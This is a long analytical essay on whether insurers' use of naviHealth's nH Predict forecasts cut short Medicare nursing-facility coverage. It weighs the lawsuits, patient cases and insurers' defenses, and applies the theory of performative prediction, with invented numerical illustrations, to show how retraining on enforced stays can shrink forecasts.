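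UnitedHealth adds that Congress wanted private plans to control the use of care. It cites the expectation in a 1997 congressional report that these plans would bring Medicare "innovations that have helped the private market contain costs". It also quotes CMS, which wrote in a 2023 rule that utilization management tools help "reduce inappropriate utilization". Before CMS finalized that rule, the insurers' lobbying group AHIP used similar reasoning to urge the agency not to limit plans' flexibility in managing care after a hospital stay.

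This is a good argument for letting insurers review nursing-facility stays, but it doesn't settle how they may do it. In the same rule, CMS told plans to base decisions on each individual's circumstances and not on software that fails to account for them. That is compatible with Congress's wish to save money, since a plan can save a good deal even if it ends coverage only for people who no longer meet Medicare's test.

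### Humana's defense

Humana hires naviHealth but doesn't own it, and faces a separate lawsuit in a Kentucky federal court. When patients sued in December 2023, Humana said in a statement quoted by Ross and Herman that it used various tools, including "augmented intelligence", to "expedite and approve" requests for care, and that only physician medical directors issued denials. It said it based coverage decisions on patients' health needs, the medical judgment of doctors and clinicians, and CMS's guidelines.

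Humana went further in the *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (2025), filed with the plaintiffs. Humana called the allegations "categorically false" and said that physicians made every denial individually, "based solely on the applicable Medicare coverage criteria". It also argued that the proposed class probably includes millions of members for whom nobody used nH Predict in any capacity, including at least one named plaintiff. According to Humana, the court would have to compare medical records and forecasts person by person to find out who, if anyone, was harmed.

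The case of Susan Hagood, one of the plaintiffs, gives that objection some force. In late 2022, her doctors wanted to move her to a long-term acute care hospital, but Humana agreed to pay only for a nursing facility. If UnitedHealth is right that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for such hospitals, the forecast can't explain that refusal. Humana stopped paying for the nursing facility after two weeks. The forecast could have influenced that decision, but an administrative law judge upheld it.

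Humana's objection is mainly a reason not to treat all its members alike. The person-by-person comparison it describes would also be a good way to find out whether its denials tended to follow the forecast.

### Who chooses the date and the case

The insurers' defense is weakest on what happens before a physician opens the file. Coordinators can't deny coverage, but they choose when to review a case and whether to approve more days or refer it to a physician. Ross and Herman report that coordinators also assemble the medical records and either press for more care or recommend a denial.

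If a coordinator refers a case for review more often as the forecast date gets closer, the forecast affects who loses coverage even when every physician ignores it. Each review gives a medical director another chance to end coverage by mistake. Without such mistakes, an early review would find that the patient still qualified, and coverage would continue. Suppose a medical director who never sees the forecast wrongly ends coverage in 5 percent of the cases in which the patient still qualifies. If the mistakes are independent, a patient who needs 21 days of care and is referred three times has about a 14 percent chance of losing coverage too soon. An equally ill patient with equally careful reviewers but seven referrals has about a 30 percent chance.

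The company's staffing suggests that the coordinators' choices matter a good deal. About 1,500 coordinators handle continued stays. If each had 27 patients, like the coordinator Ross and Herman watched in 2023, the company would have about 40,000 open stays, or about 330 for each medical director, and the directors also handle prior authorization. One coordinator's list may not be typical, but physicians with anywhere near 330 open stays each can't follow every patient and must depend on coordinators to pick out the cases that need a decision.

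UnitedHealth says the forecast only assists with the schedule. Druga says the coordinator is "ultimately responsible" for setting the schedule, using clinical judgment. This is reasonable in principle, because coordinators are licensed nurses and therapists who deal directly with patients and facilities. A therapist who sees that a patient is recovering slowly can postpone the review. It is less clear how freely coordinators can do that in practice, because naviHealth also set them a target for keeping stays close to the forecast.

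Records of individual stays could test the company's answer. If coordinators set the dates by clinical judgment, reviews should come earlier for patients who recover quickly and later for those who don't, whatever the forecast. If reviews and referrals cluster around the forecast date for both groups, clinical judgment probably has little effect on the dates. UnitedHealth says it offered the plaintiffs records for a statistically valid random sample of the proposed class and that they never responded.

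## The critics' case: the forecast works as a limit on coverage

Patients' lawyers, nursing-home groups and the people suing UnitedHealth and Humana argue that coverage tends to end on or near the forecast date, whatever naviHealth calls the forecast. David Lipschutz of the Center for Medicare Advocacy, a nonprofit that helps patients appeal, told Ross and Herman that firms describe the forecast as a suggestion but "it ends up being a hard-and-fast rule". Patients and care providers in several states described the same pattern to KFF Health News. If the critics are right, nH Predict has added a limit on covered days that is not part of Medicare's coverage test.

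### Three patients

Frances Walter, the 85-year-old with the shattered shoulder, had a forecast of 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17. Medical notes from June 2019 recorded her pain at the top of the scale, and she was allergic to pain medicine. She could not dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help. She stayed on, spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with little money. More than a year later, a judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of care.

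Walter's file also contains better evidence than the dates. naviHealth repeatedly cited the forecast when assessing whether she met Medicare's criteria, not only in the medical director's note.

Dolores Millam broke her leg in the summer of 2020 and entered a Wisconsin nursing home on August 3. Her doctor had told her to keep weight off the leg for at least six weeks. Her insurer, UnitedHealthcare, used software that forecast a 15-day stay, until about August 18. A couple of days after that date, at 4 p.m. on a Friday, she received notice that payment had ended. She still needed help around the clock, and staff were moving her with a Hoyer lift, a hoist for patients who cannot use their legs. After the denial, a speech therapist wrote that memory problems made it unsafe for her to live independently.

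Millam lost her first two appeals. She went home in late October after nearly three months, more than five times the forecast, with a bill of almost $40,000. On November 25 a judge ruled that UnitedHealthcare had given no good reason to deny care and should pay in full. The judge may have heard only one side, since there is no mention of a contribution from the company in the official record. Livanta, which decided the fast appeal, had agreed with the insurer that she had no medical need for daily skilled nursing. Still, more than three of her doctor's six weeks remained when the notice came.

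The third case comes from LeadingAge, an association of more than 5,000 nonprofit organizations that care for older people. In *Statement for the Record*, Fallon (2023), a LeadingAge vice president, told a Senate subcommittee about a patient whose nH Predict report gave an average stay of 13.2 days for similar people. The patient had been prescribed intravenous medicine for another 16 days. Fallon said that Traditional Medicare would have covered all the days on the medicine and that the private plan did not.

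That probably overstates the law. Some people can have infusions at home or as outpatients, and they would not meet Medicare's test for a facility stay. Casey Schwarz, a lawyer at the Medicare Rights Center, which advises patients, told Ross and Herman that without all the details it was hard to say whether such denials broke the law, though patients her group had helped in similar situations had won their appeals. The case shows a forecast far shorter than the prescribed treatment. It is weaker evidence that the plan stopped paying on the forecast date, because Fallon does not say when payment stopped.

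### Do other stays follow the pattern?

In *Testimony for the Health, Education, Labor & Pensions Subcommittee* (2023), the Wisconsin lawyer Christine Huberty told senators about a similar case, that of Jim, an 81-year-old recovering from pneumonia and Covid while having chemotherapy. nH Predict gave a range of 14.2 to 17.8 days, and his doctors recommended 30 days of daily therapy. The denial came on day 16 and coverage ended on day 18. Jim went home on day 25 because he was afraid of the bill, although he could not climb the three stairs into his house. His family appealed twice and eventually won.

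Ken Drost, 87, was recovering from hip surgery in early 2023 when Security Health Plan moved to end his coverage after 16 days. KFF Health News reports that naviHealth had forecast exactly 16 days. He paid $2,624 for another week and lost two appeals, but the insurer agreed to pay just before his hearing. One of LeadingAge's members said that reviewers "tend to stick to the last covered day identified in their model", perhaps adding a day or two. Nursing facilities lose money when coverage ends early, so their account should be treated with as much caution as the insurers'.

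Huberty gave a longer list of clients in *Testimony for the United States Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations* (2023). Seven of the nine cases include the doctors' recommendation, the day of the denial and the day the patient left the facility.

| Patient | Doctors' recommendation | Day of denial | Day of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79, brain cancer and surgery | 6 to 8 weeks | 28 | 57 |
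| 71, seizure, pneumonia and broken hip | At least 4 weeks | 7 | 50 |
| 82, two broken ankles | At least 4 weeks | 15 | 30 |
| 75, stroke | At least 9 weeks | 33 | 134 |
| 78, broken shoulder and colostomy bag | At least 6 to 8 weeks | 17 | 41 |
| 80, hip surgery | 8 weeks | 24 | 70, after a stroke |
| 86, broken upper arm | 8 weeks | 17 | After 78 |

All seven denials came well before the doctors' recommended time was up. But Huberty does not give the forecasts, so we can't tell from the list whether the denials followed them. The denials also came after too many different lengths of stay for a single cut-off to have applied to everyone. She said her clients with private plans were "lucky to receive 14" days, yet eight of the nine on her list got at least that many before the denial.

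LeadingAge's *Blumenthal MA Plans Will Be Held Accountable* quotes her as telling the senators that these patients "usually return home at the time prescribed by their physician". Three of the seven left within two days of a time their doctors had given. The other four stayed at least two weeks longer. One of those four left only because he had a stroke, and another's doctors blamed part of the delay on a gap in therapy during his appeal. The doctors' estimates were better guides than the denial dates but were often too short.

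### The right to an individual assessment

The critics' main legal authority is *Fox v. Bowen*, a 1987 ruling about nursing-home patients whom Medicare had refused physical therapy. The judge held that each patient has a right to "an individualized assessment of his need for daily physical therapy". The government could not let its claims contractors deny care under "blanket rules not supported or authorized by any applicable law or regulations". The case was about government-run Medicare, but private Medicare plans must apply the same coverage criteria.

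Toby Edelman, a lawyer at the Center for Medicare Advocacy who had represented patients for 46 years, told Ross and Herman that the ruling forbids rules of thumb and that naviHealth's algorithms are "much more than rules of thumb". In her view, an assessment is not individual if the number of days is already in the software.

naviHealth replies that its physicians do assess each patient individually. It could add that nH Predict gives different patients different numbers, unlike a rule that nobody gets more than 14 days. This is a fair distinction, but it doesn't answer Edelman's point. A number calculated on arrival can't reflect an infection caught in the second week. If a physician reads the chart and finds that the patient no longer needs skilled care, the forecast has done no legal harm. If the physician ends coverage because 16.6 days have passed, it has replaced the assessment that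 *Fox* requires.

Some evidence suggests the assessments can rest on little information. Huberty says that when plans settle a case, they often admit they did not have the patient's hospital, nursing-home and doctors' records when they issued the denial. She gives no count, and a plan might have had a summary of them. But a physician without those records would struggle to judge whether that patient could manage at home.

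Fallon also cites a federal regulation that bars reviewers from denying coverage based solely on "general inferences about patients with similar diagnoses". The quoted phrase comes very close to describing nH Predict. However, the regulation covers home health care, so it supports her argument about nursing facilities only by analogy.

Another legal argument concerns patients who have stopped improving. A federal court in Vermont approved a settlement in *Jimmo v. Sebelius* in January 2013, in which the government agreed that coverage depends on the need for skilled care, even if that care can only slow a patient's decline. Yet LeadingAge's members report that plans end coverage when progress in therapy slows, and one said this usually happened to patients recovering from a stroke.

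Someone who needs a therapist's skills every day just to keep the ability to swallow may qualify for coverage until the 100-day ceiling. The date when similar people went home is a poor guide to when that coverage should end, and a forecast built from patients who mostly recovered and left would be far too short.

Even under the maintenance standard, Medicare does not pay for custodial care, which is help with things like washing, dressing and using the toilet that doesn't require trained medical staff. Critics' stories sometimes obscure this limit. Walter and Millam could not get to the bathroom alone, which is distressing but does not by itself show that they qualified for coverage. To qualify, they had to need a nurse's or therapist's skills every day.

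Plans cited this exclusion in all nine denials on Huberty's list, so they did give a reason other than a date. Huberty says they often misapply it, because Medicare's manual tells reviewers not to base the decision on how disabled patients are or how likely they are to recover. One plan stopped paying for an 89-year-old with a broken leg after three weeks, saying she would need custodial care for the rest of her life. She had two more months of rehabilitation and went home to an active life.

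### What the lawsuits allege

The estates of two patients, Gene B. Lokken and Dale Henry Tetzloff, brought the Minnesota case in November 2023. The *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth and naviHealth illegally used artificial intelligence "in place of real medical professionals" to deny elderly patients care their plans owed them. The amended *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2024) lists eight plaintiffs, including the Lokken estate, who are suing on behalf of everyone in a similar position.

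According to the law firm AGG's summary, *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, the plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth overrode patients' own doctors using a model it knew had a 90 percent error rate. They say it did so because it knew that only about 0.2 percent of members would appeal. This is a much more serious charge than careless use of an average, and much harder to prove. UnitedHealth denies that the software replaced its physicians' decisions.

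The patients suing Humana in Kentucky similarly allege that the company illegally denied them care with the help of naviHealth's forecast. One of them, Susan Hagood, developed sepsis after she reached the nursing facility. Her son told Ross and Herman that she was still incapacitated when Humana stopped paying. The reporters don't give a forecast for her, so it can't be compared with the two weeks that Humana covered.

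There is less evidence about Humana's own practice than about UnitedHealth's. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained internal documents from both companies, but as of October 2024 it could not tell how much Humana used predictive technology to deny requests for admission. It did find a 2020 policy in which Humana acknowledged that outside contractors might use artificial intelligence in their work for the company.

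### How much a match of dates can prove

Lawyers and reporters found nearly all of these patients because something had gone wrong. Patients who were content to go home on the forecast date had no reason to call a lawyer, nor did those whose plans paid for an extra month. Some stays would also end near the forecast date by chance. Suppose nH Predict had no influence on 100,000 stays, its forecasts were right on average, and actual stays varied around them in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 days. About 10,000 stays would still end within a day of the forecast. A lawyer who saw a few dozen of those could honestly report a pattern.

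The critics have a good answer to part of this. An accurate forecast would explain why coverage ended on the predicted day for patients who had recovered, but judges found that Walter and Millam still qualified. If a patient needs 40 days of care, there is no medical reason for a mistaken denial to fall on day 17 rather than day 10 or day 30. But these are only two cases, and they became prominent partly because coverage ended on the predicted day.

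Other cases fit the critics' account less well. Gary Bent's first denial came 19 days after the discharge date naviHealth had first given his wife. Judith Sullivan's nH Predict report did not mention that she could not climb stairs or that she had a surgical wound that needed daily dressing changes. The nurse who ran her facility thought Traditional Medicare would most likely have kept paying. But a judge sided with UnitedHealthcare, so a gap in the report does not show that the decision was wrong.

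Matching dates also can't establish who made the decision. If a review was scheduled for the forecast date, the dates would match even if the physician had never seen the forecast. This is the most plausible innocent explanation, given what Ross and Herman reported about the timing of reviews, but it can't fully explain Walter's case, because the physician cited the forecast.

Huberty accepts that humans may well make the final decisions. But she argues that if they did in Jim's case, they ignored a choking episode, unsafe oxygen levels and a note that read "Currently not safe to return home with wife." She thinks a review on day 16 should have led to more days of coverage.

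The timing of repeated denials is further evidence that dates influence coverage decisions. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations hearing *Examining Health Care Denials and Delays in Medicare Advantage* (2023), said some patients could predict the day a denial would come. Michelle Freed, whose mother had a UnitedHealth plan, came to expect denials on Thursdays. The nursing home would appeal and win, and the next denial would arrive the following week.

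*Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Lipschutz, 2026) reports that this continued after the federal rules changed in 2024. It cites a review in which Acentra Health, the contractor that decides fast appeals in 29 states, examined private plans' decisions to end nursing-facility coverage. The reviewers judged that 92 percent of patients still needed skilled nursing or therapy when the notice came. Repeat notices during the same stay made up 27 percent of the private plans' notices and often came at weekly intervals. A second or third denial comes after the original forecast date has passed, so a regular cycle of reviews explains the weekly pattern better than the forecast does.

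Acentra also found that private-plan members filed 93 percent of the nursing-facility appeals it handled between May 2024 and April 2025, though they made up only 51.6 percent of Medicare members in its states. They filed about twelve times as many appeals per member as people in Traditional Medicare. Some gap is expected because in Traditional Medicare the facility decides when the patient is ready to leave, and it earns nothing by ending a stay early. The figures also cover plans that may not use nH Predict. Huberty told senators that her agency saw the same practices at every private plan and that there was "no one culprit". This suggests that the incentive to shorten stays would lead to early denials even without naviHealth's software.

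The patient's bill is the same whether the forecast influenced the physician or only the date of the review. The difference could matter a great deal to the Minnesota plaintiffs, who are suing for breach of contract. If a physician then made a genuine decision, proof that the forecast set the review date would not be enough to show that UnitedHealthcare broke its promise about who decides.

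## The case from prediction theory: acting on a forecast changes the outcome

The data look the same however a forecast comes to influence a denial. If a plan stops paying on day 17 because the forecast was 17 days, and the patient goes home, the records show a 17-day stay and the forecast looks perfect. Economists have worried about forecasts like this for almost a century, and computer scientists now have a mathematical theory of them called performative prediction, in which using a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. The theorists mostly had loans, traffic and online platforms in mind, so applying their results to nursing-facility stays is an inference. But the theory explains how a program can become more accurate while patients get less of the care they need.

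### Can a public forecast be correct?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his reasoning that people would react to any forecast with enough authority and reach, and that their reactions would change the outcome. A forecast can defeat itself this way, as when drivers crowd onto a road because a traffic service predicted it would be clear. It can also fulfil itself, for example when a warning that a bank will fail starts a run on the bank. According to *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023), a 1948 work by the sociologist Robert Merton on self-fulfilling prophecies set off a wider debate about whether social scientists could make correct public predictions at all.

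Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* that a public forecast can be correct even though, unlike a private one, it can change what people do. Let R(f) be the outcome after someone publishes the forecast f. The forecast is correct if R(f) = f. They proved that at least one correct forecast exists if the outcome has upper and lower limits and R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Herbert Simon reached the same result for election forecasts, also in 1954.

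Suppose the average length of stay must lie between 0 and 100 days and changes without jumps as the forecast changes. If the forecast is 0, the actual average must be at or above it, and if the forecast is 100, the actual average must be at or below it. So as the forecast rises from 0 to 100, the two must be equal at some point. A forecast of that value comes true even though people have acted on it.

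A forecaster may still be unable to find the right number because, as Palacio-Vera points out, they would have to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. The theorem also has no bearing on whether the outcome is good. A prediction that a bank will fail counts as correct if it causes the run that ruins the bank.

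### Models that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning. The standard theory of machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source, as if patients would stay the same number of days whatever the program forecast. The paper replaced that assumption with a "distribution map", D(θ). Here θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts in the model, and D(θ) is the pattern of cases and outcomes that results once people make decisions with that model. For a length-of-stay program, D(θ) would describe the patients and how long they stay while the program is in use, which could change under a different program.

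The theory also needs a measure of error, called the loss and written ℓ(z; θ), where z is one case with its outcome. A common choice is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The "performative risk" is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

The model appears twice in this formula because changing it changes both the forecasts and the outcomes being forecast. A forecaster can therefore reduce the error by fitting the forecasts to the outcomes, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by changing the outcomes so that they are easier to forecast, which they call steering.

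A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which nothing people hear challenges what they already believe. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, with each candidate judged on the data it would itself produce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that optimality is much harder to confirm. Data from the current model are enough to check stability, but checking optimality requires knowing what would happen under every alternative.

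Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable model need not be optimal. In a version with invented numbers, suppose the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time when the forecast is 50 percent, and each percentage point added to the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the true chance. A forecast of 75 percent is stable because it raises the true chance to 75 percent. But the optimal forecast, the one with the lowest average squared error, is about 83 percent. This forecast is too high, since it raises the true chance to only about 77 percent. However, it also makes the coin slightly more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the overestimate adds.

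### What retraining does to an average

When data change, companies usually retrain their models. Perdomo and colleagues study a simple version, repeated risk minimization, in which the company uses a model, collects the outcomes, fits the best new model to them, and starts again:

next θ = the model with the lowest average loss on data from D(current θ)

The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates for nH Predict. Suppose a program cannot distinguish three equally large groups of patients, who need 10, 20 and 30 days of care respectively, so it gives them all the same forecast. If it is trained on stays that nobody cut short, the forecast with the lowest average squared error is the mean, 20 days.

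Now suppose the plan ends every longer stay when it reaches the forecast and lets the others end when the patient is ready. The three groups stay 10, 20 and 20 days, an average of 16.7. The company retrains the program on these stays, and the forecast falls to 16.7. In the next round the groups stay 10, 16.7 and 16.7 days, so the forecast falls to 14.4, and the round after that lowers it to 13.0. Each round removes a third of the remaining gap between the forecast and 10 days. After eight rounds the forecast is within half a day of 10, the number of days that the patients with the smallest needs require.

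This can happen without anyone intending it, even when the analyst who retrains the program uses real stays and averages them correctly every time. If the plan cut a stay off at 16.7 days, the data show only that the patient needed at least that long, but the program treats the stay as complete.

Partial enforcement is probably more realistic, since some patients win appeals and some coordinators get extensions. If the plan cuts only half of the stays that exceed the forecast, the forecast falls from 20 days to 18.3, then 17.8, and settles at 17.5. The average stay is then also 17.5 days, so the average error is zero and retraining no longer changes the forecast, although patients still need 20 days on average.

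The average stay is 2.5 days shorter only because the plan cut the stays of a third of patients. Half of the 20-day group lose 2.5 days each, and half of the 30-day group lose 12.5. Someone who compared the average forecast with the average stay would not see these cuts.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

The sensitivity, ε, is the most that outcomes can shift for each unit of change in the model. The shift is measured by the "earth mover's distance", which for lengths of stay is the smallest average number of days by which the stays in one set must change to match those in the other. The strong convexity, γ, is how steeply the loss curves upward on either side of the best model. When the curve is steep, the data determine the best model more precisely. The smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope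 of the loss can change when the data or the model change. If β is large, a small shift in outcomes can change the best model substantially.

Outcomes must respond to the model weakly enough that each round of retraining changes the model less than the round before. Each round then reduces the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of its previous value.

For a single forecast and squared error, γ and β are equal, so their ratio is 1. The condition then requires that a one-day change in the forecast change stays by less than one day on average. If the plan cuts all longer stays and the forecast is between 10 and 20 days, a one-day change affects two of the three groups, so the sensitivity is two-thirds, which is why two-thirds of the gap remained after each round. If the plan cuts only half of the longer stays, the sensitivity in that range is one-third, and the forecast settles sooner.

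When the forecast is below 10 days, full enforcement changes everyone's stay, so the sensitivity is 1 and the condition fails. A forecast of 6 days produces 6-day stays for all three groups, which makes 6 days the best forecast. The same is true of any forecast of 10 days or less, so there are many stable forecasts and retraining never corrects any of them. Palacio-Vera describes something similar in groups of people who all do what they expect the others to do, as in a bank run. In such groups, a forecast can come true simply because everyone believes it.

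Retraining can also fail to settle. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one-half and 1 if it is lower, so each retraining flips the forecast between 0 and 1 forever. They also showed that dropping any one of the theorem's three assumptions, on sensitivity, convexity or smoothness, can prevent convergence.

Convergence means only that the numbers have stopped changing, not that the system is working well. If the plan in the illustration cuts every longer stay, the forecast settles at 10 days, which leaves patients an average of 10 days short of what they need.

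### The most accurate forecast can be the most restrictive

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, every stable model lies close to every optimal one. A company that simply retrains its model would then end up with nearly the lowest error available. But in the three-group illustration, the forecast with the lowest error is also the harmful one.

The table gives the mean squared error of several forecasts, each applied to every patient. The last column shows the average number of days of needed care patients lose if the plan cuts all longer stays to the forecast length.

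| Forecast (days) | Error if nobody acts on the forecast | Error if the plan cuts all longer stays | Average days of needed care lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 291.7 | 0 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 166.7 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 15 | 91.7 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 166.7 | 166.7 | 0 |

If nobody acts on the forecast, 20 days is the best choice. If the plan cuts all longer stays, a forecast of 10 days for everyone has no error, because the patients who need 10 days leave when they are ready and the plan makes everyone else leave at the same time. This forecast predicts need poorly, and all of its accuracy comes from steering. The forecast of 30 days, which lets every patient get the care they need, has the largest error in that column.

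Ten days is the longest of the performatively optimal forecasts. Forecasts of 5 days and one day are just as accurate, so a company that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer 10.

This result depends on strict enforcement. If the plan cuts short half of the longer stays, the optimal forecast is 17.5 days, the same as the stable one, because a very short forecast would be badly wrong for the patients who stay on. If it cuts short nine in ten, the optimal forecast is 12.5 days.

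Nothing public suggests that naviHealth chose its forecasts to minimize this kind of error. The illustration partly resembles Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. But Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a prediction can change its outcome without anyone deliberately manipulating a measure.

### A pull in both directions

The forecast falls in the illustration because the plan shortens long stays and leaves short ones alone. If every stay instead ended halfway between the forecast and what the patient needs, a forecast of 20 days would produce stays of 15, 20 and 25 days for the three groups. The average would still be 20, so retraining would not change the forecast. If the forecast started at 16 days, retraining would raise it to 18, then 19, and eventually close to 20.

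Pulling stays toward the forecast from both directions narrows their spread without changing the mean. In this case, it halves the standard deviation, from 8.2 to 4.1 days. The forecast becomes more accurate with no drop in average care, but individual patients are still worse off. Those who need 30 days lose five, and those who need 10 spend five extra days in a facility.

Records of stay lengths should show whether the forecast pulls stays in one direction or both. If a plan only shortens stays, many will end at the forecast and the average will fall. If the pull works both ways, stays that would have ended earlier will also lengthen. A one-sided pull seems more likely because naviHealth's variance target limited only overruns. Still, a nursing facility paid by the day has a reason to keep a patient until the expected coverage runs out. Plans could shorten some stays while facilities lengthen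 others, and the average would then fall more slowly or not at all.

### Separating the forecast's effect from the patient's condition

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study forecasts that directly affect the outcome of the person they concern. A bank that predicts a high risk of default, for example, may charge more interest, which makes default more likely even though the borrower's details stay the same. Much of the earlier research instead considered people who change their details to get a better prediction, as when a loan applicant closes a credit line. Kim and Perdomo named the direct effect on outcomes "outcome performativity" in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022). The term fits a patient whose age and diagnoses stay the same while the forecast influences when coverage ends.

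In the simplest version that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues analyze, the outcome equals a part that depends on the person plus α times the forecast, where α is the strength of the forecast's effect. The two-way pull above is an example with α equal to one-half. The researchers show that a model trained under one set of forecasts will be inaccurate under another, and that the error grows with α and the difference between the forecasts. If α is one-half and a company switches to forecasts that are four days shorter, a model it trained beforehand will overestimate stays by two days.

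Measuring how much a forecast affects a stay requires knowing how long the same patient would have stayed with a different forecast. Records alone usually can't show this. If a program always forecasts 17 days for patients with certain details, the records contain no patient with the same details and a forecast of 25 days. If those patients stay 17 days on average, the program could have predicted well, or the plan could have enforced the prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no number of such records can show which explanation is right.

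The paper also identifies conditions under which the problem can be solved. The most reliable is some randomness in the forecasts. A company could randomly add a day to a forecast or subtract one, then compare patients who were otherwise alike. Randomness in the decision that follows the forecast can also work, if the forecast affects the outcome only through that decision.

Rounding can also help reveal whether a forecast affects a patient's stay. Suppose staff work to whole days, so that a forecast of 16.4 becomes 16 and a forecast of 16.6 becomes 17. Patients with forecasts just below and just above 16.5 are nearly identical, so a clear difference in their stays would probably be an effect of the forecast. The remaining option is to use a program whose formula is more complicated than the true relationship between patients' details and their stays, but this relies on assumptions that are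 hard to check.

All of these methods require a record of each forecast alongside the outcome. The random sample of patient records that UnitedHealth offered would therefore be much more useful for this purpose if it included the forecasts.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' original theory compares one model with another but doesn't consider the case with no model in use. It therefore can't define the effect of introducing a model, which is arguably what matters most to patients. In the three-group illustration, the stays of 10, 20 and 30 days represent the case without a model. For nH Predict, that case would have to come from stays that the forecast did not influence.

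### How much power the forecaster has

The same forecast can matter a great deal in one company's hands and hardly at all in another's. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this, designed for digital platforms:

P = the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause by any action open to it

The firm's actions are the predictive models it could use, and whoever measures its performative power chooses which data to count. Suppose the data are days in a facility, and three equal groups of patients currently stay 10, 20 and 30 days. If the plan could enforce any forecast of 10 days or more, its most drastic action would be to enforce 10 days for everyone, which would shorten the groups' stays by 0, 10 and 20 days. Its performative power would be the average cut, 10 days. If half the patients in each group could get the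 cut reversed, it would be 5 days.

An investigator can estimate this without knowing the firm's goals or how its software works. That could be useful in a case like the Minnesota lawsuit, where the court refused to give the plaintiffs the source code. The investigator would still need a credible estimate of how long patients would have stayed otherwise.

Hardt and colleagues proved that performative power limits how much a firm can gain by steering. A firm with no performative power can only learn from existing conditions, much as a small seller has to accept the market price. In their economic model, a monopoly has the most power, and being able to tailor predictions to individuals increases it. Competition and outside options reduce it, and two firms whose services are perfect substitutes have none.

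These results come from a model in which people adjust their own details to suit a platform, so they apply to insurance only by analogy. The point about outside options still fits nursing facility patients well. A patient whose coverage ends can appeal or pay, and Judith Sullivan's 18 extra days cost more than $10,000. A plan probably has more power over people who can't afford to wait for the result of an appeal. Competition may also help less than one would expect from the number of insurers, because several of them hired naviHealth and so relied on the same forecaster.

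The philosopher van Basshuysen argues in *Performative Power in Science* that a prediction's power to change outcomes depends on its reach, whether people accept it and how relevant it is to them. A staff target can make up for a lack of acceptance. It gave coordinators a reason to work toward a forecast even when they thought it was wrong for a patient.

### Steering as a legitimate aim

People often predict an outcome in order to change it. Some American school districts forecast which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can help those students, and ideally the help would make every such forecast wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals using readmission forecasts for the same purpose, and contrasts this with a forecast of death that leads doctors to withdraw treatment and so helps cause the death.

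In *Austinian model evaluation*, van Basshuysen (2023) defends steering as a proper purpose for some models. For example, economists design auctions, school admissions and systems for matching organ donors with patients, and they want the real institution to behave as the model does. He argues that people should judge such a model by whether using it achieves its purpose. Where steering is objectionable, he thinks the problem is the means used.

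Van Basshuysen names Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard as critics of his position, and *Performative Paternalism* reports the objection that performativity is "never a legitimate purpose for a model". On this view, scientists who steer people with predictions impose their own values while appearing neutral, which leaves the public and policymakers less able to decide for themselves. Philosophers have not settled the question, and *Performativity Untangled* includes it among recent controversies. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that such predictions create new responsibilities for the people who develop, use and regulate them.

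UnitedHealth could reasonably accept van Basshuysen's argument. When a forecast prompts early planning that gets a patient home sooner, it has changed the outcome for the better. But the company would then have to defend both the aim of shorter stays and the means of achieving them, and the forecast's accuracy would not justify either.

Van Basshuysen also warns against treating a correct prediction as proof that steering worked. In his example, a government pays people to get vaccinated and uptake reaches the level its advisers predicted, but people would have got vaccinated anyway because they care about their families. Similarly, a stay that ended on the forecast date does not prove that steering caused it to end then.

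### How far the theory applies to nH Predict

The illustration gives all three groups the same forecast, whereas nH Predict adjusts its forecasts for diagnoses, abilities and living situation. A program that could distinguish the groups would forecast 10, 20 and 30 days, and enforcing those forecasts would deprive nobody of needed care. The downward drift comes only from differences that the program does not account for. Some such differences certainly exist, including infections that patients catch after admission, but their size is unknown.

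It is also not public whether naviHealth ever retrained nH Predict on stays that the forecast had shaped. Without retraining, the forecast in the illustration remains at 20 days. If the plan cuts every longer stay to 20 days, the average falls to 16.7 days and no further. That is much less alarming than a drift toward 10, but patients who need 30 days still lose 10 of them.

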